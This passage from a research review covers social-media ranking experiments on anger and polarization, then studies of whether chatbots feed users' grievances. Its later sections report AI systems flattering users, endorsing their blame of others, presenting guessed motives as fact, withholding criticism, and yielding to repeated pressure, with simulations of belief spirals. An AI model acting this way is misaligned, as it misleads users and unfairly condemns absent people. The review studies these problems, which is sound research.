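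Tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations (SD) more anger and made readers 0.27 SD angrier. The differences were larger for political tweets, at 0.75 SD for the writer's anger and 0.37 SD for the reader's. The engagement-based feed contained more hostility toward political opponents, and its tweets made readers feel 0.17 SD worse about the other side. However, it also made readers slightly happier overall.

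When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like those they were shown, users rated the political tweets chosen by the algorithm 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues therefore built another feed for each user from the tweets the user had said they wanted. This feed contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it left out attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People may dislike hostility toward their own side more than they dislike hostility in general.

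The readers' ratings measured how angry they felt, which is closer to outrage than a count of shares is. But a reader may be angry at the wrong a tweet describes or at the tweet's author. Milli and colleagues also asked for ratings immediately after each tweet, so they could not tell whether the anger lasted.

### Changing how much hostility people see

Researchers can alter a feed without the platform's help with a browser extension that reorders posts before the user sees them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used this method on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign.

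The experiment lasted ten days and included 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. For the first three days, everyone saw their normal feed. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile political posts far down the feed for some participants and added such posts for others. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. An LLM scored each political post on eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of them.

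Participants in the reduced-hostility group saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts than their control group, while those in the increased-hostility group saw 23 percent more. The added posts, about 11 a day, agreed with the participant's own politics. Although the reduction was much larger than the increase, the effects were similar in size in both directions.

| Outcome, in points on a 100-point scale | Less hostility | More hostility |
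|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, while using X | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger, while using X | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, while using X | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that the changes in warmth after the experiment equal three years or more of the usual growth in hostility between Americans of different parties. That growth is less than a point a year, so the comparison makes the changes sound larger than they are. The uncertainty range for the 2.11-point increase was 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be tiny. Most participants, 74 percent, did not notice that the extension had affected their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

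The changes in anger were clearer but seem to have been short-lived. Participants reported them in brief surveys within the feed, but the researchers found no reliable difference in a survey after the experiment. That later survey may have been less sensitive, because it asked how often people had felt each emotion on social media over the past week. Neither survey asked whom participants were angry at or whether they wanted anyone punished. Still, the experiment shows that hostile posts from a person's own side can make them angrier, at least for a while.

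### Large experiments that found little change

Other experiments have found much smaller effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a series of large experiments that researchers ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram. The researchers replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political ads. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

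In an experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X, turning on the ranked feed made their political opinions more conservative, and the change persisted after they returned to a chronological feed, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026). But Stray and colleagues note that the same experiment found no change in affective polarization, which is how people feel about the other party.

Stray and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. They compared normal feeds with five alternatives designed to inform people or reduce division. Overall, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by only 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly toward their own party.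 The researchers found no effect on empathy for the other side or on support for partisan violence.

One of the five alternative feeds demoted posts containing moral outrage, insults or similar hostility, and promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. It reduced polarization by 0.042 SD. Another feed only promoted the constructive posts, and its effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two feeds was not statistically distinguishable from zero either, so these results don't establish that demoting outrage made the difference. A feed that added reliable news without demoting anything reduced polarization by a similar amount, 0.044 SD.

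### How the results may fit together

The findings may disagree partly because the researchers changed different things. A chronological feed can still be full of hostile posts if a user follows hostile people. Removing reshares or like-minded sources also removes plenty of harmless material. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly and removed nearly all of them, which may be why they found a clearer effect.

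The timing of the measurement probably matters too. Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet as soon as people had read it, while the chronological feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram measured general attitudes weeks or months after the change began. Anger at a post can fade without changing what a person thinks of the other party. But fading can't be the whole explanation, because Stray and colleagues still found a small effect on polarization after several months with the altered feeds.

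Platforms and elections also differ. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn in a commentary that findings about Facebook may not apply to TikTok, and that findings about Twitter four years ago may not apply to X today (quoted in Beckwith, *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*). The Meta experiments took place around the 2020 election, while Piccardi and colleagues ran theirs in summer 2024 with people who saw at least some politics in their feeds.

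All these experiments could also understate the effect of changing a feed's ranking, because they changed what some people saw while the people writing the posts still received likes from everyone else. If likes have taught writers to express outrage, a chronological feed will contain that outrage too. A platform that changed its ranking for everybody might gradually change what people write, and Stray and colleagues expect that this would reduce polarization further. Their experiment could not test this, and it is uncertain how much writers would change, because likes have only a small effect from one day to the next.

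## Which causes of online outrage carry over to chatbot conversations

Most explanations of outrage on social media depend on a crowd, and a private chat has none. A chatbot would therefore have to amplify its user's outrage in some other way, most likely by agreeing within seconds, with no one else there to object.

### What a private chat lacks

| Cause of outrage | On social media | In a private chat |
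|---|---|---|
| Audience | Followers and strangers read each post | Nobody else reads the message unless the user shares it |
| Likes | They arrive in varying numbers after a post | There are none, but the chatbot may agree at once |
| Reputation | Outrage can show loyalty to a group | No group is present |
| Provocative content | Ranking brings up other people's posts | The user picks the subject and the chatbot picks what to mention |
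| Perceived norms | Many angry posts make anger seem normal | One voice answers, and nobody contradicts it |

Some chatbot conversations have an audience. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews describes users of X asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to settle arguments in front of everyone reading the thread.

A chatbot's agreement resembles a like on social media, but it is more predictable. People learn mostly from rewards that surprise them, so a user who has come to expect agreement should learn little from being rewarded with it. Agreement may matter more as information than as a reward, because a chatbot's reply usually includes reasons and a like doesn't.

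A ranked feed can show people a stranger's misdeed that they weren't looking for. Kotran (2026) points out in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* that a chatbot answers what the user asks. It therefore probably introduces users to fewer new misdeeds. But once the user brings up a grievance, the chatbot selects which facts and arguments to mention. Batista and Griffiths (2026) note in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that search engines can only select from existing pages, while an LLM writes new text on demand. An LLM can therefore keep producing support for whatever the user suspects.

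A feed also tends to include someone who disagrees. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that a chatbot's single, confident voice can create a "manufactured consensus", partly because many users see chatbots as neutral. A user may take one agreeable reply as a sign of what any reasonable person would think. Ghosh and colleagues propose showing several personas with different views side by side, but researchers have rarely tested such designs on real users.

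Personalization could make the lack of dissent matter more. Matthews argues that chatbots behave basically the same for everyone until users give them context. Someone who complains about the same colleague every evening gives a chatbot a lot of context, all from one side. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, it could treat last month's accusation as fact.

### Two feedback loops

A chatbot's agreement can create a feedback loop within a conversation. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the user, now more confident, voices a stronger version, which the chatbot also accepts.

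Preference training creates a slower feedback loop. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes how users rate validation highly, so each new model validates them more. Because these ratings train the chatbot, rather than the person posting as likes do on social media, they also affect people who never rated anything.

Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that users can reward harmful replies with high ratings. In one study, users rated conversations higher than ordinary ones when the conversations risked distorting their beliefs or leading them to act against their values.

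However, the developer's loop does not seem to be making chatbots steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy over time. Participants in their experiment were also slightly less willing to reuse the extra-sycophantic chatbot than the ordinary one, although the statistical evidence was weak. The researchers suggest that existing chatbots may already agree with users about as much as users want.

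The messages were about decisions such as how to invest money or whether to support a policy, and the comparison across models used only first replies. A chatbot that gives balanced investment advice might still side with someone complaining about a colleague, especially after 20 messages.

### When a user treats agreement as evidence

Suppose a colleague leaves a user's name off a joint report. The user thinks malice and forgetfulness are equally likely explanations. The user tells a chatbot that the omission looks deliberate, and the chatbot agrees.

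Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update a belief on new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The user assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the colleague acted from malice as it is if the colleague did not. Each time the chatbot agrees, the user therefore doubles their estimate of the odds that the colleague acted from malice.

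| Agreeable replies | Odds of malice | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 8/9 |

After three replies, the user is 89 percent sure that the colleague was malicious but has learned nothing new about the colleague. If the chatbot would have agreed whether the colleague was malicious or forgetful, its agreement is not evidence for either, and the odds should have stayed at 1 to 1, or 50 percent.

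The user calculated correctly but was wrong about where the evidence came from. If the user had suggested that the colleague forgot, three agreeable replies would have lowered the probability of malice to 1/9.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths modeled a general version of this problem. A user has some initial evidence, *d*₀, and considers several hypotheses that might explain it, giving each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). The user picks one hypothesis, *h*\*, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells it to the chatbot.

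An unbiased chatbot would ignore *h*\* and draw its next example, *d*₁, from the real world. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws an example from those we would expect to see if *h*\* were true. The user doesn't know this and updates as if the example came from the real world:

*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With an unbiased chatbot, the user's belief gradually moves toward the hypothesis that best matches reality. With a sycophantic one, the user grows more certain of *h*\*, whether or not it is true. This requires no wishful thinking or bias from the user.

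Batista and Griffiths also proved that, averaged over all the hypotheses users might pick and the examples they might get, the probability of each hypothesis stays exactly the same:

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

This happens because the examples depend only on what users already believe, so they add no information about the world. For example, 100 people might start out thinking the same colleague was equally likely to have acted out of malice or simply forgotten. Fifty tell a chatbot they suspect malice, and the other fifty say the colleague probably forgot. After three agreeable replies of the kind above, the first fifty put the probability of malice at 8/9 and the others put it at 1/9. The average is still 1/2, but the two groups now disagree sharply.

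To test the model, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

Someone who guesses "even numbers that increase by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. The sequence 2-8-14 is more useful because it fits the rule but not the guess.

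| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot thus performed much like the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Another chatbot was instructed to praise participants but not told how to choose sequences, and 11.8 percent of its users found the rule. That is no worse than the ordinary chatbot's result, so the choice of examples may matter more than flattery.

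The random sequences had an advantage because the researchers knew the rule and made sure every sequence fit it. Nobody can give a chatbot a similar list of facts about a colleague's motives. The experiment also had no group that worked without a chatbot, and the task took the typical participant 5.4 minutes and gave them nobody to be angry at. The results support the idea that chatbots can make people overconfident by choosing convenient examples, but the experiment didn't test whether chatbots make people blame others.

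### Spirals toward a false belief

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modeled longer conversations. Their simulated user considers a question with two possible answers, and each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each answer as often as they believe it. A user who is 70 percent sure of malice voices that suspicion 70 percent of the time.
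2. The chatbot privately receives two facts relevant to the question.
3. The chatbot replies with one claim. With probability *π*, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user just voiced, even if it has to invent something. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

A few early replies can send the conversation in one direction, even though the chatbot has no aim of convincing the user of either answer. The user's belief affects what they say next, which affects the chatbot's next reply.

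In the simulations, users started at even odds, and each fact had a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth. A catastrophic spiral meant that a user became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. Each reply could change the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so a spiral required at least 12 more replies supporting the false answer than the true one.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and detectably more common when 10 percent of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users spiraled. The United Nations University article calls the spiral "structurally guaranteed", which overstates the result, because the other half became confident of the truth.

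Requiring the chatbot to be truthful reduced the problem but did not remove it. If the user voices the false answer, a truthful, impartial chatbot would reply with a fact supporting it 40 percent of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports the false answer, which happens 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²). In the example of the report, the colleague may have thanked everyone else by name and also finished the report at two in the morning. A chatbot that mentions only the first fact makes malice seem more likely without lying.

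Warning users also helped in simulations by Chandra and colleagues. The simulated users knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was during the conversation. They spiraled much less often than unwarned users, but when 10 to 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, they still spiraled more often than with an impartial chatbot. When the percentage was higher, they noticed the pattern and became skeptical, so spirals became less common again. Sycophantic replies that selected true facts misled these users more often than replies that invented claims, probably because selective facts are harder to detect.

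### From the models to real grievances

Real users may resist sycophancy better than the simulated ones. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. It also brought people with opposite leanings closer together, especially those who used AI at least weekly. The researchers suggest that experienced users expect some sycophancy and allow for it, so a chatbot misleads them only when it is more sycophantic than they expect.

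That explanation is less reassuring when the user has a personal grievance. A chatbot has plenty of information about investing, but its only information about the colleague is what the user typed. Once the user allows for its tendency to agree, its reply may add little information. The chatbot could still supply useful background, such as how often people forget to credit coauthors, or suggest asking the colleague what happened. Doing so probably matters more than being polite.

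The models also don't directly represent anger. They represent beliefs, and the belief that someone acted from malice is only one part of outrage. Chandra and colleagues compare the spirals to co-rumination, in which adolescent friends repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts, but the known results of co-rumination are anxiety and depression.

Sycophancy in these models reinforces charitable interpretations as much as blame. A user who keeps suggesting innocent explanations for a colleague's behavior would become more certain that the colleague meant no harm. Sycophancy would therefore amplify outrage mainly among users who arrive with an accusation, and they may well be the most likely to bring up a colleague.

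### Whether companies profit from provocation

Some writers expect chatbots to reverse the effects of social media. The philosopher Dan Williams calls LLMs "a technocratising force" that shifts influence back toward experts (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the journalist John Burn-Murdoch reached a similar conclusion from a simulation of political conversations.

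The commercial argument for this view is that social media companies earn money by holding people's attention, while chatbot companies earn it by giving useful answers. Hanania (2026), who builds on Williams, argues that people pay for AI because they want an accurate picture of the world. He doubts that a chatbot advertised as telling people what they want to hear would sell many subscriptions. Kotran adds that developers build their models first for businesses, whose lawyers, bankers and consultants need accurate answers.

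William Brady, who led the research on likes and outrage, disagrees. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, he and Finkel argue that the business model matters, not the technology. OpenAI began showing ads to free users of ChatGPT in February 2026, and within six weeks its advertising revenue had passed an annual rate of $100 million. The company says, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you."

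Brady and Finkel reply that advertisers don't have to influence any particular answer. A company that depends on attention will gradually favor whatever brings users back, and they think validating people's political grievances will do that better than challenging them. The sociologist Mark Carrigan, in *How will generative AI firms seek to optimise their models*, called the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 a sign of things to come. But he also mentions the backlash against the update, which suggests that users can punish a company for too much flattery.

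The two sides are partly talking about different customers. A law firm that pays for accuracy has little influence over how a free chatbot answers someone complaining about a colleague. Hanania's point about advertising also doesn't account for sycophancy that users don't notice. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective, according to the United Nations University article. A company could therefore sell a sycophantic chatbot to people who want an accurate one.

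Brady and Finkel rely mostly on an analogy with social media and offer no evidence that ads have changed a chatbot's replies. Even if a company wanted users to return as often as possible, comforting them might work better than making them angry, because a chatbot's reply doesn't have to compete with other posts in a feed.

Accurate answers don't necessarily calm people either, as the angry replies to fact-checked posts showed. Matthews describes an argument on X after an immigration agent killed a driver, Renee Good. Users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over, and Grok said she had not. That answer could settle the factual question and still make some people angrier at the agent.

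Researchers could test the two positions by sending the same grievances to the free version of a chatbot, which carries ads, and the paid version over several years. If the version with ads increasingly endorsed users' accusations while the paid version did not, that would favor Brady and Finkel, especially if the company knew that such replies brought users back. If both versions questioned accusations as often as before, or more often, that would favor Williams and Burn-Murdoch. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding of no increase in sycophancy supports the optimists, but ChatGPT had carried ads for only about eight months when they reported it.

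## How chatbots reply to angry and aggrieved users

Researchers test whether chatbots side with angry users by sending the chatbots complaints and scoring the replies. These studies, called audits, measure only what the chatbot writes. So far, no audit of personal complaints has measured anyone's anger afterwards.

An audit also has to measure how often chatbots tell users that someone else acted badly, because that seems likelier to feed outrage than telling users that they acted well. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots affirm users' actions 49 percent more often than people do, but affirming a user's actions is different from blaming someone else.

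### Comfort, reframing and endorsement

Chi and colleagues conducted the most detailed audit of such replies. They took 2,991 Reddit posts, half from venting forums and half from advice forums, and sent each one to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna three times, once with no special instructions, once with instructions to answer as the writer's close friend, and once with instructions to answer as their licensed therapist. Two other LLMs then scored the roughly 9,000 replies for nine behaviors.

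Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which behaviors tend to occur together, sorted the nine into three groups.

| Group | Behaviors | How often each behavior appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Acknowledging feelings, calming the user, affirming the user's worth | 80–93% of replies |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology, contradicting the user's judgment of blame | 68–85% |
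| Endorse | Agreeing about who is to blame, stating guesses about motives or outcomes as fact, raising the emotional intensity | 19–40% |

Suppose a user writes: "My sister skipped Dad's 70th birthday dinner and texted that she was tired. I cooked for two days. She has never cared about this family."

| Kind of reply (invented) | Text |
|---|---|
| Endorsing | I'm sorry. After two days of cooking, of course you're hurt. She stayed home because the family isn't a priority for her, and that was selfish. |
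| Reframing | I'm sorry. After two days of cooking, of course you're hurt. A short text can leave out a lot, and she may have been more worn out than she let on. You could ask her how she has been. |

Both replies offer the same comfort and both are calm. But the endorsing reply also supplies a motive and a verdict.

### How far replies go in assigning blame

For replies that agreed with the user about blame, Chi and colleagues scored how strongly they agreed, on a scale with four steps.

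| Step | What the reply does | Example from the scoring guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comments neutrally | "It sounds like a difficult situation for everyone involved." |
| 2 | Calls the conduct wrong | "That was unfair and disrespectful." |
| 3 | Condemns the conduct emphatically | "They were completely wrong to treat you like that" |
| 4 | Condemns the person's character or takes sides against them | "That's toxic behavior. You deserve better than people like that." |

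The endorsing reply about the sister would be at step 2, because it calls what she did selfish without condemning her as a person. Step 4 is closest to the contempt in moral outrage.

Most endorsement was calm, and only 18.6 percent of replies raised the emotional intensity, for instance by telling users they should be furious. This was the rarest of the nine behaviors, less common than agreeing with users about blame or sounding certain about other people's motives. A program that counts moral-emotional words would miss much of this endorsement, since a sentence like "the family isn't a priority for her" contains no obvious ones.

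These percentages are not the share of replies that feed a grievance. The LLM judges could count a behavior as present even at step 1, for example when a reply only restated the user's view and attributed it to the user. Agreement about blame also included agreement with users who blamed themselves.

The Reframe group has the opposite problem. In one example from the scoring instructions, a user blames themselves and the reply says that a coworker behaved unprofessionally. The reply raises the Reframe score because it contradicts the user's judgment of blame, yet it could make the user angrier at the coworker.

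Other audits suggest that chatbots rarely leave a social situation unexplained. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 replies to ambiguous situations, such as an unclear text message. Only nine kept the ambiguity. The rest settled on what was happening, what the other person meant or what the user should do. Such interpretations can be charitable, so this finding shows a tendency toward certainty rather than blame.

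How readily a chatbot gives a verdict also depends on the model. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) tested four models with requests for everyday moral judgments, and none ever refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit opinion in about 65 percent of its replies, while the other three more often discussed the situation without a verdict. The percentages from GPT-5.6 Luna may therefore not apply to other chatbots.

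### Venting, friends and therapists

Chi and colleagues compared posts by 14,040 people who had used both venting and advice forums. The venting posts contained more all-or-nothing language (0.66 SD) and more moral language (0.30 SD). The model's replies to venting also contained more soothing (0.58 SD) and more endorsement (0.31 SD) than its replies to requests for advice.

The difference in endorsement shrank to 0.23 SD after the researchers adjusted for the posts' length, topic, negative emotion and amount of interpersonal conflict. Other features of the posts could explain the remaining difference, but the pattern suggests that chatbots agree most with the people who are likely to be angriest.

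The instructions to act as a friend or a therapist are better evidence of cause, because the model answered the same posts under each.

| Change from no special instructions | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 SD | −0.08 SD | +0.21 SD |
| Therapist | +0.48 SD | +0.22 SD | −0.10 SD |

The friend and therapist roles both made replies more comforting, but the friend role increased endorsement while the therapist role reduced it. Friend replies were 13 percentage points more likely than therapist replies to state motives or outcomes as fact, and 7 points more likely to agree with the user about blame. The two roles did not reliably differ in how often they raised the emotional intensity. The gap in endorsement was larger when users vented than when they asked for advice.

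These shifts are small, but they came from two short sentences of instructions, and many people who seek emotional support from a chatbot ask it to play one of these roles. The therapist replies also show that a chatbot can comfort people and still question their interpretation. The researchers did not collect replies from friends, so it is unknown whether the friend persona endorses more than a real friend would.

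### Endorsement that readers miss

Companies could detect endorsement by asking users about the replies if users noticed it. To test whether people do notice, Chi and colleagues showed 94 US adults one post each and its three replies, and asked them to look for the same nine behaviors. Two annotators from a university counseling program had separately scored 60 of the 90 replies in the test.

A majority of the ordinary raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained annotators had marked, or 60 percent, with a margin of error from 42 to 75 percent. They caught 67 percent of reframing and 86 percent of soothing. They seldom reported endorsement that wasn't there, so their main mistake was missing it.

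The raters also found the replies about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend replies averaged 2.87, the therapist replies 2.78 and the replies without a role 2.73. A company that judged its chatbot by such ratings would probably not notice if the chatbot began to endorse more accusations.

It is less clear that preference training rewards endorsement. If it strongly did, we might expect people to prefer the friend replies, but they showed no clear preference. However, the therapist replies were more soothing, which could have made up for any lack of agreement. The raters were also reading about a stranger's problem, and someone whose own sister had just let them down might want agreement more. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which tests how far chatbots protect a user's self-image, examined preference data directly and found that the data do reward sycophantic behavior.

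Even the trained annotators often disagreed about endorsement. Their agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.64. Agreement was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing. The 60 percent detection rate therefore applies to the cases clear enough for both annotators to mark.

The LLM judges' endorsement scores agreed fairly well with the annotators' average (0.63 and 0.65) and more closely with each other (0.75). This supports using them to score thousands of replies, although LLMs may make the same mistakes when judging text that another LLM wrote.

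### When the chatbot knows how the user feels

A chatbot can also make a conflict look more one-sided by leaving out what the user did wrong. Li, Menon and colleagues tested this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), using seven models and 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They presented each post once as a story about somebody else and once as the user's own message.

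The models often criticized the narrator when a post was presented as a story but withheld that criticism when the same post came from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7 percent of its critical judgments in this way, and Llama 3.3 70B withheld 46.3 percent. The models rarely criticized the user but not the narrator. Only the story version included a request to comment on the narrator's actions, which may explain part of the difference.

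Adding a note that the user had recently been feeling a certain emotion raised the share of criticism withheld by an average of 12.9 percentage points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. The increase for anger was between those for loneliness and joy. Since even joy had an effect, the models may soften their criticism whenever they learn about a user's feelings, not just when the user seems vulnerable.

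Li and colleagues tested chatbots on 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions and found that users' negative emotions mostly made the models evasive rather than agreeable. When told that the user had been angry, GPT-4o was 63.2 percentage points more likely to switch from disagreeing to taking no position. The exact figure is uncertain because GPT-4o had disagreed with only about 40 of the posts to begin with, but an angry user may still get a noncommittal reply more often than a supportive one.

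This audit measured whether chatbots blamed the user, but not how often they condemned the other person. If the user had picked a fight with the sister the week before, a chatbot that fails to mention it leaves her looking like the only one at fault. But a chatbot can withhold criticism of the user without condemning the sister.

Knowing more about users does not always make chatbots side with them. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented user profiles with details such as age, job and personality. An LLM then compared the replies each model gave with a profile to those it gave without one. If profiles made no difference, each kind of reply should win half the comparisons.

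| Situation | What the judge compared | Replies with a profile that scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conflicts | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Moral conflicts | Assignment of responsibility | 50.3% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of the user's framing of the problem | 26.8% |
| Debates | Openness to the user's position | 70.4% |

In moral conflicts, giving the models a profile of the user made their replies warmer but didn't change whom they held responsible. With a profile, the models usually challenged the user's framing more when giving advice, but they yielded more in debates. Kelley and Riedl argue that personal details strengthen whatever role the model is already playing, whether adviser or peer.

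A complaint can start as a request for advice and turn into a debate if the user objects to the answer. The profiles also contained traits rather than past complaints, so the audit can't show what happens when a chatbot has stored six months of a user's accusations against the same person.

### The gender of the accused

How harshly chatbots condemn an act may depend on the wrongdoer's gender. For *Harsher on Male?* (2026), Si, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,298 stories of misconduct, each with a male-wrongdoer and a female-wrongdoer version, and gave them to ten models. In conflicts between partners, replies about male wrongdoers contained 3.3 more punitive words on average than replies about female wrongdoers, and placed full blame on the wrongdoer 23 percentage points more often. GPT-5.4, for example, fully blamed 90.2 percent of the men and 67.9 percent of the women.

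The difference in full blame was only about 6 points in public conflicts, such as disputes at work. This contrast may matter because the men in the stories about couples had girlfriends and the women had boyfriends, so the models could have been responding to the victim's gender as well as the wrongdoer's. In the public stories, only the wrongdoer's gender changed.

In all these stories, users describe something wrong they did and ask whether it was reasonable. A harsh answer therefore condemns the person reading it, and might make them feel guilty or defensive rather than outraged at someone else.

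*Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) is closer to complaints about another person because it had models label abuse in posts about the writer's partner. Among posts about female partners, Llama 4 detected emotional abuse in 41.77 percent of those written by women and 31.65 percent of those written by men. Although labeling a post is a different task from answering its writer, both audits suggest that a chatbot may take a complaint about a boyfriend more seriously than the same complaint about a girlfriend. Researchers could test this by sending identical complaints that differ only in the gender of the accused.

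### After the first reply

The audits by Chi and colleagues and by Li and colleagues scored only the first reply, but a user with a grievance may keep arguing. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had an LLM play a user who sent five messages and pressed the chatbot to agree. In the example they use to explain their scoring, a team lead suspects, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A chatbot fails if it first says the motive is unproven, then calls the delay deliberate because the user has written "I need you to take my side".

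The researchers tested eight recent models with 390 such scenarios. The share of conversations with at least one sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On average, the models gave in to pressure in 33 percent of conversations. In 16 percent, they gave praise or blame that went beyond the evidence, which is closer to feeding outrage than giving in to pressure is. Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends.

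About 94 percent of the failures came after the first reply. If failures were spread evenly, we would expect 80 percent, because four of the five replies come after the first. The excess suggests that audits of first replies understate how much a chatbot will eventually concede.

The overall failure rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They wrote two versions of each scenario and, when they could, kept one that DeepSeek had failed. Their simulated users were also more persistent than many real people would be.

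Instructions to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models; for GPT-6 Astra, it fell from 27.4 to 3.1 percent. The instructions also made the models' replies colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored or misrepresented users' feelings, or overrode their choices, in 41.8 percent of the scenarios designed to test this, up from 5.5 percent.

A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth largely avoided this drawback. It cut Gemini's sycophancy rate from 64.4 to 24.9 percent without making its replies colder. The researchers had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result agrees with Chi and colleagues' finding that the therapist role increased comfort and reduced endorsement.

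*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. The estimated chance that the chatbot would ask a follow-up question fell by about 6.5 percentage points a week when users described distress caused by outside events, and by 8.3 points a week when the distress came from within.

The chatbot also set limits or referred users to outside help more often when replying to this inner distress. Direct pushback accounted for only 8 percent of that increase, so the chatbot was mostly withdrawing rather than challenging users' beliefs.

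Chu and colleagues studied distress in general, not anger, and GPT-4.1 is an older model. But if chatbots ask fewer questions, their endorsement could be more likely to mislead, because they can learn about the other side of a quarrel only through the user. For example, a chatbot that never asks how a user's sister has been won't find out that she had come home from a double shift on the evening they quarreled.

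## How chatbots frame divisive political issues

Chatbots can draw on a huge amount of writing about political issues such as immigration or abortion, and much of it is angry, so they could bring moral-emotional language into a conversation that the user began calmly. In the audits so far, chatbots mostly give reasons and take positions near the political middle, but they lean toward the user's side once they can guess what it is. Few of these audits measured how strongly the replies condemned anyone.

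### Moral words in persuasive arguments

*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) is an early comparison of moral language in human and LLM arguments. It used data from an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. The 56 claims covered topics such as police body cameras and lab-grown meat. Arguments by Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus changed opinions about as much as arguments by people. Similarly, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans.

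Claude's arguments used more moral language than the human ones. They averaged 12.09 on a count of moral words, 22 percent more than the human average of 9.91. The difference was 32 percent for words about moral wrongs such as harm and cheating.

| Word | Uses in Claude's arguments | Uses in human arguments |
|---|---|---|
| suffering | 111 | 9 |
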